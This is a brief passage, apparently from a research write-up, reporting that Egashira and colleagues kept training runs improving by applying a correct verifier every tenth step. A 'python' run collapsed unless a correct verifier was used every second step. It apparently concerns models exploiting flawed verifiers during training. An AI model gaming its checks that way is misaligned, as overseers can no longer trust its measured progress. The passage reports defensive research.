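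Using a correct verifier occasionally may also help. When Egashira and colleagues used one on every tenth training step, runs that would have levelled off kept improving. The "python" run still collapsed, and needed a correct verifier on every second step to avoid this.
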